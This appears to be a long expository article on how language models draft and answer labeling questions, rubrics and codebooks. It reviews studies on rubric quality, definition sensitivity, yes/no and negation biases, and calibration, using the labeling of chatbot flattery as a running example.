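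The study's only comparison with human-written questions involved 118 people in South Africa. GPT-4o reviewed 30 questions from an American survey on climate change and suggested changes to five for South African readers. Participants rated the changed questions slightly clearer than the originals (3.97 against 3.87) and slightly less biased (2.51 against 2.58), but neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The model also started from human-written questions instead of drafting its own.

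People found GPT-4o's survey questions readable, and a chatbot may well be good at editing, but these ratings don't show that the questions measure the right thing. The drafted rubric for the SQL request would probably have scored well for clarity too.

### Showing the model what experts wrote

If drafts miss what experts consider important, one remedy is to show the drafting model some of the experts' work. Dhole tested this on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which physicians wrote criteria worth positive or negative points. For each new conversation, the prompt includes the physicians' criteria from the 20 most similar conversations, and Qwen3-14B, a small open model, drafts new criteria.

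Dhole scored replies to 300 conversations by the drafted criteria and by the physicians' criteria, then compared the scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.426 when the model drafted criteria without examples and 0.545 when it was given similar examples. With examples, the drafts missed 41% of the physicians' criteria instead of 56%, but they were more repetitive.

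Retrieving similar examples explains only part of the improvement. Random examples raised the correlation to 0.466, and similar examples raised it to 0.495 when the model reasoned before drafting, as it apparently did in the first two conditions. Switching the reasoning off raised it further, to 0.545.

A published sample suggests another reason why examples help. A woman is in labor at a small rural health post and asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model drafted five criteria with positive points, adding up to 17, and five with negative points, adding up to −17. But all five negative criteria describe good behavior, such as "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", which is worth −5. The scoring rule adds the points for every criterion that a reply satisfies. An ideal reply would therefore score:

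17 − 17 = 0

A reply that met the five positive criteria and ignored every warning would get the full 17 points. Reversed signs like these may explain why the average score was −0.035 under the drafts written without examples, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' criteria. When the model was given similar examples, its sample draft for the same conversation reversed only one of five criteria, and average scores came close to those under the physicians' criteria. Part of the improvement may come from getting the signs right.

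The second draft was also more specific, and mentioned the lack of equipment and the need to prepare for transport. But neither draft included a penalty for recommending maneuvers that a woman in labor can't perform on herself, which was one of the physicians' most practical points.

### Training a model to draft

In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write rubrics. Each model first learned from example rubrics, then improved without expert help by comparing its own drafts.

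1. The model drafts eight rubrics for the same request.
2. A second model writes a reply designed to satisfy each one.
3. Every rubric scores every reply.
4. A rubric earns a high reward if the reply written for it also does well under the others.

The main part of the reward for rubric i is

rᵢ = (1/m) × Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ / Pⱼ)

Here m is the number of usable rubrics, sᵢⱼ is the score that rubric j gives to the reply written for rubric i, and Pⱼ is the highest score possible under rubric j. Suppose there are three rubrics, and the reply written for the first earns 80% of the available points under its own rubric and 50% under each of the others. The first rubric's reward is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.6. A narrow rubric produces a narrow reply, which loses points under the other rubrics. Other, smaller rewards encourage questions that separate good replies from bad ones and don't duplicate each other.

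Chen and colleagues tested their models on 700 requests in health, finance, law and research, with eight replies to each. They measured how closely the ranking of the replies under a model-drafted rubric matched the ranking under an expert's. For their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.160 before training to 0.383 after the first stage and 0.457 after the second. GPT-5.2, with no special training, reached 0.434, and the other general models scored between 0.275 and 0.406.

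This is a big improvement for a small model, but the result is only slightly better than what a strong general model achieved from a prompt. A correlation of 0.457 still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts, and it dropped to 0.179 among the three best replies to each request. Some drop is normal when the replies are so similar in quality, but these rubrics would be little help in choosing between good replies.

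The method can correct omissions that vary from draft to draft, but not one that all eight drafts share, because then no rubric penalizes it. Retrieval has the advantage here because its examples add material that the drafting model didn't produce.

### Where drafts come close

RubricBench also gives accuracy by type of request. The figures below come from one drafting method with two models.

| Type of request | Gemini 3 Flash, own rubric | Gemini 3 Flash, experts' rubric | DeepSeek-v3.2, own rubric | DeepSeek-v3.2, experts' rubric |
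|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 74.2% | 85.5% | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2% | 84.4% | 55.6% | 89.2% |
| General chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 61.3% | 79.7% |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 58.7% | 92.6% |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 31.3% | 95.0% |

Model-drafted questions came closest to human-written ones on instruction following, where they were 8 to 11 points behind. That category has only about 100 pairs, but the result fits the other studies. If a user asks for a letter of about 250 words, a model will reliably draft a question about the length. Models also do well with familiar qualities of conversation, such as coherence, which people have described many times. In both cases, the model mostly has to turn what somebody has already said into a question.

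Model-drafted questions do worst when the decisive question depends on a judgment that nobody has written down, such as whether to refuse a request or admit that it can't be done. Drafting is harder still when the question also requires specialist knowledge, as the physicians' criteria show.

Some labeling questions take more judgment to write than others. "Does the customer ask for a refund?" takes little, and a chatbot's version is probably as good as anyone's. A question about flattery takes much more, because the chatbot can't tell from the word alone why the company cares about it. A company that explains its reason in the prompt, or includes a few replies that its experts have already labeled, should get a better draft.

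Most of the people in these studies needed a new rubric for every request. The company needs only one set of questions for all 10,000 replies, so it is more practical to have an expert rewrite the draft. But a question missing from that set also does more harm, because it affects every reply to which it would have applied rather than the verdict on a single request.

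## How the drafting model's categories and definitions reach the labels

The drafting model shapes the labels through the questions it omits, the distinctions it draws, the borderline cases it leaves to a default, and how finely it divides the categories. The flattery question involves all four.

The question "Does the reply contain excessive praise?" sorts replies by how strong the praise is. The company could just as well have asked whether the user deserved the praise. Judged by strength, a glowing review of a brilliant essay is flattery and a mild "nice work" about an essay full of mistakes is not. Judging by merit would reverse both labels.

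The omission is false agreement, as in the reply about 18 − 12.

The many chatbot replies that open with "Great question!" are borderline cases. The draft has no rule for stock courtesies, so the answering model has to decide how to treat them, and its choice can determine the label of every reply that opens this way. Llama 3 had a similar default for hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama 3 often labeled harmless texts as hateful, and that adding a definition to the prompt reduced these errors. The models in that study had the most trouble with texts that repeat a hateful remark to condemn it.

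The company could put compliments and false agreement in one category or in two. If they share a category, a fall in compliments can hide a rise in false agreement. But if the company uses ten narrow categories, there may be too few examples of each to train a classifier.

### Why agreement scores don't reveal an omission

An agreement score covers only the questions that labelers were asked. In the earlier example, two labelers answered the flattery question for 100 replies, both said "no" to 65 of them, and kappa was 0.625. Kappa would be the same whether none, eight or 40 of those 65 replies confirmed a false claim without praising the user, because it depends only on the labelers' answers, and "no" is the correct answer to a question about praise.

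The omitted cases count as agreement, since both labelers say "no" to them. If the company added a question about false claims and both labelers caught all eight, kappa would rise only to 0.67. No one could tell from such a small rise that the first set of labels had missed eight of the 43 replies that at least one labeler would then mark as flattering.

A questionable default is sometimes easier to notice than an omission, because people tend to disagree about borderline cases. But if a model answers the questions and treats "Great question!" the same way every time, its labels will be consistent, and no disagreement will expose the default.

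### Eight models and the same interviews

*Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) proposes an eight-step audit to measure how much the categories depend on which model drafts them, and tries it on 668 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted in one organization. The interviews covered six themes, such as AI training and employee engagement. For each theme, eight models from five companies read the same 15 interviews and each wrote a codebook, for a total of 48. The prompt asked for the fewest well-separated codes (the categories a passage can receive) that would cover the material, up to a maximum of 30. Every code needed a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and an example.

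Each model then labeled all 13,166 passages three times with its own codebook and three times with Claude Opus 4.8's, the shared reference. Opus needed only one set of runs because its own codebook was the shared one, so there were 6 × 3 × (2 × 8 − 1) = 270 coding runs. The table gives each model's averages over the six themes when using its own codebook.

| Model | Codes per theme | Passages that received a code | Agreement between runs (alpha) |
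|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7% | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5% | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1% | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1% | 0.83 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3% | 0.76 |

More codes didn't reliably capture more of the material. DeepSeek's 25 codes applied to a smaller share of passages than Opus's 22.

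The codebooks also divided the same subject differently. For workload, Opus had separate codes for overall sustainability, working hours, the causes of the workload, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 had three codes: intensity and sustainability, how teams prioritize and allocate tasks, and fragmentation and task switching. A manager using Opus's codebook could count how often employees mention a lack of recovery time. Under GPT-4.1's, those remarks would probably be counted as part of intensity and sustainability, but the manager could count complaints about task switching. Someone who saw only one codebook would have no reason to notice that it lacked the other's distinctions.

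Models also differed in which codes they marked as ordered scales, such as low to high satisfaction. On employee engagement, Haiku marked 15 of its 16 codes as ordered, while DeepSeek marked none of its 27. A researcher who accepted the model's draft would report average levels with Haiku's codes but counts with DeepSeek's.

Agreement between repeated runs of one model ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, but agreement between different models applying the shared codebook was only about 0.69. A company that used Fable 5 alone would see 0.92 and might conclude that the categories were clear, although other models applied the same kind of codebook differently. Models weren't noticeably more consistent with codebooks they had written themselves, so high consistency doesn't show that a codebook suits the material.

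The agreement scores make omissions even harder to see, because two runs that both assign no code to a passage count as agreeing completely. If a codebook has no code for some subject, every run may skip the passages about it, which raises the score. Models left roughly a quarter to two fifths of the passages without a code, though some of these blanks were failed outputs. A catch-all code for relevant content that fit no other code could have exposed some of the gaps.

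Tamme and colleagues had no human codebook for comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether 15 codes or 25 suited the interviews better, or what all eight models overlooked. Each model also drafted only one codebook per theme, so chance may explain some of the differences between models. This matters most for the contrast between Haiku and DeepSeek, which rests on two codebooks, and less for the average sizes, which rest on six per model. The range of sizes may also exaggerate the differences among current models, because the three lowest averages come from models released in 2025, while the other five averaged between 22 and 25 codes.

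### Categories that people would have changed

Other studies include a human codebook. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a trained researcher coded a set of interviews using seven broad codes and 65 narrower ones. Language models given the same interviews produced ten broad codes and 22 narrower ones. Almost all of the models' codes had a counterpart in the researcher's list, so the main difference was how finely they divided the material. The researcher had five specific research questions, which may explain the extra detail.

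Evidence on the quality of the models' categories is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jennings and colleagues in which 31% of GPT-4's codes matched human codes, 26% were reasonable alternatives, and 42% were not reasonable. But in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know the source of each code preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 choices and described them as concise and specific. The two results are compatible because a code can describe a passage well even when the full set of codes divides the subject badly.

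If the first draft divides a subject badly, the models may not fix it, even when they can revise the categories as they work through examples. *SCALE* (2025) tested a system in which two copies of GPT-4o, each with the persona of a social scientist, labeled texts in batches of 20, discussed their disagreements, and then revised the codebook. They could add, remove or change categories. One task was to identify emotions in 100 texts about the poisoned water supply in Flint, Michigan. Both copies kept all twelve emotion categories in every round, though human experts eventually dropped two because they overlapped with others.

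The researchers suggest that the agents lacked the theoretical knowledge to notice overlaps, such as those between anger and disappointment or between happiness and pride. A simpler explanation is that the agents began with a plausible list and had no strong reason to change it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and it covered only one task with a model that is now obsolete. The agents did improve codebooks in smaller ways, by adding examples and clarifications. A company that asks its chatbot to "improve" the flattery draft may get a clearer version of the same categories.

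The accuracy score did not reveal the problem either. GPT-4o scored 0.91 on the emotion task, but the score counts each emotion for each text as a separate yes/no decision, and the correct answer is probably "no" for most of them. If each text had exactly one of the 13 possible labels, a program that never assigned any would score 0.92.

### When the answering model has its own idea of the concept

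Suppose the company corrects its draft and writes a full definition of flattery. The correction only helps if the model answering the questions applies that definition. The model was trained on many uses of the word "flattery" and may still rely on the meaning it learned from them. If the same model drafts and answers the questions, that meaning can affect the labels twice, through the questions and through the answers.

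Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied this with nine models and five datasets of toxic language from social media, gaming, news comments and forums. Each dataset defined toxic language differently. For instance, some counted any disruptive behavior, while others required an attack on a group.

They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used embeddings to measure how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences in difficulty between datasets. This analysis included a sixth dataset, for 54 pairs of models and datasets. The correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained and doesn't prove that the model's idea of toxicity caused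 the errors. Still, it suggests that asking a candidate answering model to define flattery before using it would be an easy precaution.

Adding definitions, examples or both corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the name of the task. The correction rate was lowest, at 20.8%, for errors made with more than 90% confidence. Some apparent errors may be faults in the reference labels, which no definition would correct.

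Even the 34.8% overstates the benefit. Without a definition, models were wrong on 19.7% of texts, so correcting that share of those errors should have raised accuracy by almost 7 points. With the right definition, average accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 82.0%, and adding examples did no better. The extra instructions must therefore have turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

Another part of the study suggests that models do use the definitions they are given. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the labels shifted in the expected direction. The share of positive labels was 7 to 12 points too low with narrow definitions, which required an attack on an identity group, and 9 to 13 points too high with the broadest ones. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, compared with 88% for the right definition, so it did not reveal the mismatch.

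A written definition can evidently make a model stricter or more lenient overall while leaving many of its individual mistakes in place.

### Swapping one definition for another

A change in labels after a change of definition could also be a reaction to new wording. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, separated the two effects. They collected 25 published definitions of six contested concepts and had three models label the same texts under each. They also paraphrased some definitions without changing the rules. For any two prompts, they calculated:

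disagreement = texts with different labels / texts labeled under both prompts

Definition sensitivity is the share of replies that two competing definitions label differently, averaged over pairs of definitions. The paraphrase floor is the same average over pairs of wordings of a single definition. If a narrow and a broad definition of flattery gave different labels to 90 of 1,000 replies, and two wordings of the broad definition gave different labels to 30, the sensitivity would be 9% and the floor 3%.

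| Concept | Definition sensitivity, range over three models | Paraphrase floor, range over three models |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5% to 47.1% | 5.6% to 12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3% to 53.7% | 11.7% to 15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1% to 41.1% | 10.9% to 13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9% to 30.4% | 7.6% to 11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3% to 61.0% | 4.9% to 22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9% to 5.0% | 1.4% to 2.2% |

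For every concept and every model, changing the definition had 1.8 to 7.0 times the effect of changing the wording, so the models were responding to the rules.

Changing the definition also changed how the models labeled individual texts. One text describes dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. Under the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition of a protest, all three models included it. Under the 2024 edition, which excludes pickets by striking workers, all three left it out and cited that exclusion. Another text describes about a dozen people outside a school, demanding that a board member resign. The models counted it as a protest under a definition with a minimum of three participants, but not under one with a minimum of 50. If a drafting model writes "a large public gathering" into a question, that wording determines how small gatherings like this one are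 labeled, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Some of the figures are easy to misread. The researchers deliberately included unclear cases for protest and assassination, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism, so the effects would probably be smaller in ordinary collections of texts. The figures for hate speech are low partly because no model labeled more than 3.3% of the texts as hateful under any definition. The 61.0% for fake news comes from Claude Sonnet 5, which often gave an entire batch of up to 50 texts the same label. When the researchers reran one of those batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

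The study also doesn't show that the models applied the definitions correctly. Two definitions of assassination allow a partial check. They are identical except that one requires the victim to die, so any text that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. Of the texts that models included under the stricter definition, they included only 90% to 96% under the looser one, so some labels contradicted each other.

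The texts often lacked facts that a definition required, such as the size of a crowd. Models could answer "indeterminate" in these cases. Under one protest definition, Gemma 4 labeled 9.1% of the texts as protests and 63.2% as indeterminate. If the drafted question had allowed only yes or no, the share labeled as protests could have been anywhere from 9.1% to 72.3%, depending on the default answer for indeterminate texts.

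### When models ignore the definition

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* reports a very different result from a harsher test, in which the researchers shuffled the definitions among the category names. "March", for example, might come with the definition of a rally. On protest reports, Mistral-7B followed the shuffled definitions for only 10.75% of texts and kept to the original categories for 55.8%.

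The two studies probably differ because of both the models and the task. Mistral-7B is a small model from an earlier generation. Shuffling also asks a model to use a familiar word for something else entirely, whereas competing definitions of "protest" all stay close to its ordinary meaning. Few companies would ever need a model to call a rally a march, so the result is better evidence that category names have a strong influence than that models disregard reasonable definitions. (Removing the names altogether is a related test.)

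The study also found that fine-tuning two small models, or training them further, on human-labeled examples made both keep to the original categories more often on all three datasets, by 5 to 29 points. If a company fine-tunes its answering model on labels for excessive praise and later adds false agreement to the definition, the model may keep producing the old labels.

The order of a codebook's entries can also matter, at least for small models. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on classifying political events. The improved codebook added definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases, such as counting a promise of aid as an agreement and its delivery as aid. These additions raised the average macro F1 from 0.457 to 0.633, but reversing the order of the improved codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the predictions on a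 subset of 312 examples. When a chatbot drafts a codebook, it also sets the order of the entries, which people are unlikely to examine.

### Wording or choice of model

Casanova and colleagues report that accuracy varied by 17 points with the definition and by only 5 with the model, and conclude that the definition matters more. Reiter and colleagues, however, found that the choice of model produced the largest average shifts in their labels.

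This is partly because Reiter and colleagues held the definitions constant, so their study couldn't show an effect of changing them. They also measured the share of positive labels, while Casanova and colleagues measured accuracy, which can make models look more alike than their labels are. For example, if 30 of 100 tweets are hateful, a model that misses ten of them and a model that wrongly flags ten others are both 90% accurate, but the first labels 20% of the tweets hateful and the second labels 40%.

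The 17 points may also be too high as a general estimate. The example given is a dataset of news comments, where accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition. Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy was 76.4% with the worst definition and 82.6% with the best, a difference of about 6 points, close to the difference between models. Averaging may hide larger effects in individual datasets. But most of these definitions were deliberately wrong for the data, so a company choosing between two careful definitions of flattery should expect a smaller difference in accuracy.

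In the experiment with competing definitions, the share of texts labeled as protests depended heavily on both the definition and the model. Qwen 3.6 labeled 5.5% of the texts as protests under one definition and 66.1% under another. Under the ACLED dataset's definition, Qwen labeled 22.4% as protests and Sonnet labeled 54.4%.

Whether the choice of model or the detail of the instructions matters more probably depends on how familiar the concept is. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, gave four models codebooks from economics experiments and varied the amount of detail. When the models had to recognize promises in chat messages, the choice of model accounted for most of the variation in accuracy. In other tasks, the models used categories from game theory to judge how many steps ahead a player was reasoning about the other players, and the detail of the instructions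 mattered about as much as the model. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) likewise found that models rely more on the definitions they are given when the field is specialized.

Flattery is a familiar word, so an answering model is likely to rely heavily on its own understanding of it. That may do little harm for obvious compliments. But the company's definition also includes replies that confirm a false claim without any praise, which ordinary usage does not. The company most needs an explicit rule for those replies, and some evidence that the model follows it.

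## How the answer format changes the labels

The yes/no question about excessive praise lacks an "unclear" option, but its format involves other choices too. "Yes" marks flattery here, but "no" would mark it if the company asked whether the praise is in proportion to the user's work. Praise also comes in degrees, and because the format allows only two answers, the answering model chooses the point at which praise becomes excessive.

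Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" can change the labels even if every judgment stays the same. For example, the judging model in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) has three classes, "direct match", "indirect context" and "different context", and the first two count as "yes". If "indirect context" counted as "no", the share of "yes" labels would fall.

Once the company adds a question about false agreement, it also needs a rule for combining the answers. Suppose it has ten questions and labels a reply as flattering if any answer is "yes". If each question wrongly gets a "yes" for 2% of harmless replies, and these errors are independent, then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of harmless replies are mislabeled. Requiring every answer to be "yes" would instead miss many flattering replies. If there are three questions, each correctly gets a "yes" for 80% of flattering replies, and the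 errors are again independent, the rule labels only 0.8³, or about 51%, of those replies as flattering.

### Two formats with the same accuracy

Take an invented set of 1,000 items with 100 true cases, labeled once with a lenient format and once with a strict one.

| | Lenient format | Strict format |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 30 | 10 |
| Share labeled positive | 12% | 8% |
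| Precision | 75% | 87.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |

Both formats make 40 errors, so neither is more accurate. If the lenient format flags everything the strict one does, their labels differ on 40 items, 20 of which are true cases. As with the spam rules, the strict format is better for automatic decisions, and the lenient one is better if staff will read every flagged reply.

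What a classifier learns depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose they are, and let t be the real chance that an item is a true case, given everything the classifier can see. The chance that the item has a positive label is then

lenient: 0.90t + 0.033(1 − t)

strict: 0.70t + 0.011(1 − t)

A classifier that flags items it scores above 50% will flag those with t above 0.54 if it was trained on the lenient labels, or above 0.71 if it was trained on the strict ones. With enough data, both classifiers get the obvious cases right, but only the one trained on the lenient labels flags an item with a 60% chance of being a true case.

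If the errors aren't random, the classifier learns them as part of the concept. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even 95% accurate labels can distort a later analysis if the errors are related to a variable in that analysis. A company comparing flattery across topics would have this problem if its answer format missed more flattery in some topics than in others.

### Yes/no against two named options

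People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which is called acquiescence bias. One estimate puts the effect at around 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias on nine classification tasks, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of each question offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

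The table gives the share of the 3,394 English questions for which each model's answer amounted to the first option, such as "valid".

| Model | Two named options | Yes/no | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.7% | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.9% | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1% | 37.2% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 36.8% | 43.5% |

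Changing from named options to yes/no lowered the share for every model, by 15 to 41 points. Braun concludes that models lean toward the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement. The first two columns fit that conclusion, but the last one doesn't. When the question was "Do you disagree?", "no" stood for the first option, so a lean toward "no" should have raised the share above its level in the neutral version, but it fell for all five models. Braun's comparison doesn't show this because it compares the "no" answers to the disagreement question with the neutral answers for the *second* option.

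The counts fit better with a tendency to reject a category when the question names only that one. The order of the options may have contributed in the last column, where the option in question came second. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern. In German, GPT-4o's share of first-option answers rose from 17.5% to 37.5% with the yes/no format, so a format tested in one language may have a different effect in another.

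All five models are old, so current models are unlikely to show exactly these shifts. But the choice between these formats is common when drafting questions. "Is this reply flattering?" and "Is this reply flattering or fair?" look interchangeable, and a chatbot will usually write the first.

### Yes/no against a scale

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes/no answers with ratings. They asked five models to respond to 210 statements about values and 213 news headlines as particular people would. To make the formats comparable, they split the ratings at the midpoint of the scale.

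Models supported 74.5% of the value statements when rating them from 0 to 10, but 60.7% when answering yes or no. Support was also lower when they answered with 1 or 0 instead of yes or no, at 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did.

For the headlines, the researchers also reversed which answer meant "positive".

| Format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6, split at the midpoint | 39.9% |
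| Neutral letters, K and L, with their meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" ("yes" means positive) | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" ("no" means positive) | 59.3% |

The models thus labeled the same headlines mostly negative under one question and mostly positive under its reverse. Here they did favor the word "no", but they also judged more headlines negative when answering with neutral letters than when giving ratings, so a preference for "no" can't fully explain the negative labels. Compared with human ratings of the headlines, the models' ratings had no significant overall bias, while their binary answers leaned negative. This supports using a rating scale, at least for this task and for models told to play a role.

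### Word, position and verdict

In an ordinary yes/no question, the word "yes" usually comes first and affirms whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the word, its position and the affirmation, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models in 23 configurations.

Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. For each pair, the measure of bias is

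d = support when "yes" means support − support when "no" means support

A consistent model scores 0, and the extremes are −1 and 1. Huang calculated d with "yes" printed first (d₁) and with "no" printed first (d₂). Then

word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, the largest bias in the study. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect was −0.21, which implies a d₂ of −0.49. The model was biased toward the word "no" and toward the option printed last.

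Measuring the pull toward affirming requires another test, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmation. Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B, and varied their order and meaning. Sonnet 4.5 then had almost no preference for affirming or denying. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a d₁ of only −0.08, so it would have passed the usual test of asking both ways, but with neutral letters it had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming. An opposite pull toward the word "no" may have hidden it.

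Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, but a model's age or size didn't predict the bias's type or direction. So a company can't apply one standard correction for "yes/no bias" to whichever model it uses. Reasoning reduced some of the largest effects, lowering Sonnet 4.5's total bias by 0.70, but in other models it removed one effect and left another in place.

The biases were largest when a model had little preference between the options in a dilemma and almost disappeared when its preference was strong. If labeling works the same way, the answer format will mainly affect the labels of borderline items, and the errors won't be random. However, this evidence comes from moral dilemmas rather than labeling tasks, with at most 18 dilemmas in each comparison.

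### Negated questions

A drafted checklist can easily include a negated question, such as "Does the reply not exaggerate?" *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested several kinds of negation on 29 models, mostly with reasoning turned off. The questions were about simple inferences, such as whether someone who must be at a party will probably be there.

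Pooled over the models, accuracy was 52.3% for questions beginning "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but 33.6% when the same questions began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Accuracy was 29.2% for "Does it not follow that…?" and 67.7% for the same question without "not". Strong models had some of the biggest drops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

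Guessing would give about 50%, so a model at 17.5% is consistently reading the question in the opposite sense. English speakers often do the same. Someone who was there would often answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that you were there?" Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which probably explains much of the drop. Whatever the cause, misreading the question reverses the labels.

Negation also causes errors in clearly worded questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into open-ended questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. These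 weren't yes/no questions, so the rates don't carry over to labeling, but rewriting a negated question as a positive one is an easy precaution.

### Asking both ways and swapping the order

One remedy is to ask each question in both directions and compare the answers. For the news headlines, the two directions gave 23.2% and 59.3%, which average to 41.3%, close to the 39.9% from the ratings. This may be luck, since the neutral letters gave 24.6%.

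Like the statistical correction, though, an average doesn't label individual items. At least 36% of the paired answers about headlines must have contradicted each other, because the two shares differ by that much. The company would have to send those items to a person or drop them, and dropping them removes the borderline cases the classifier could learn most from. Asking both ways also requires two questions that are opposites. "Is the reply flattering?" and "Is the reply critical?" aren't, because a plain factual answer is neither. GPT-5.6 Luna's results also show that a model can pass this test and still be biased toward affirming.

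The contradictions are still worth counting. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that some open models had moderate average accuracy on questions in law, medicine and finance but almost no consistency when the framing changed.

Swapping the order of the answers corrects only for the effect of their position. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most order effects were small, but GPT-5 mini favored the last option by 23.3 points in the yes/no format and the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when AI agents should ask before acting, found that balancing the order brought every model's answers closer to the human votes.

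The numbering of a scale also affects the labels. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten frontier models rate 200 film-review sentences on a five-point scale, then reversed the scale so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative". This changed 8.5% to 19.5% of the labels. With ordinary sampling, the change was clearly larger than the difference between two identical runs for six of the ten models. Averaging over both numberings prevents an arbitrary choice of numbering from deciding the label, but when they tried it with a small model, accuracy was about one point lower.

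### Calibration

Calibration measures a model's lean and subtracts it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, used about 100 labeled questions with equal numbers of each correct answer. They recorded the log probability that the model gave to each possible answer, averaged it over those questions, and subtracted the average from the model's score on every new question:

corrected score = log probability of the answer − its average over the calibration questions

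Suppose the model's average score is −0.3 for "no" and −1.5 for "yes". It scores a new item −0.5 for "no" and −1.0 for "yes", so its answer would be "no". Subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of −0.2 for "no" and 0.5 for "yes", which changes the answer to "yes".

On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned version started at 86.6% and gained only two points. Across 12 open models, the correction reduced bias on average, and smaller models gained the most accuracy.

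But the correction rarely worked outside the setting where Bhatt and Ivanova had calculated it. It kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 10.4% of transfers to another model, 10.4% to another prompt, and 21.9% to another dataset. A company that rewords its flattery question would have to recalculate the correction. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which not every provider reveals. The test questions had equal numbers of each correct answer, but when true cases are rare, a correction that makes "yes" more likely can add more false alarms than correct detections. Wang and colleagues tried two other calibration methods on rating scales, and neither reduced the effect of reversed numbering.

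### An "unclear" option

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that four older models leaned toward "no" most strongly when they lacked the knowledge to answer. "No" was apparently their default. Letting the models answer "unanswerable" usually reduced this bias but also removed some correct answers. The table gives the share of yes/no answers that changed to "unanswerable" when that option was available.

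| Model | Correct "yes", model knew the answer | Correct "no", model knew the answer | Wrong "no", model lacked the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 25.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.9% | 59.8% | 93.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 10.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% | 7.2% | 61.7% |

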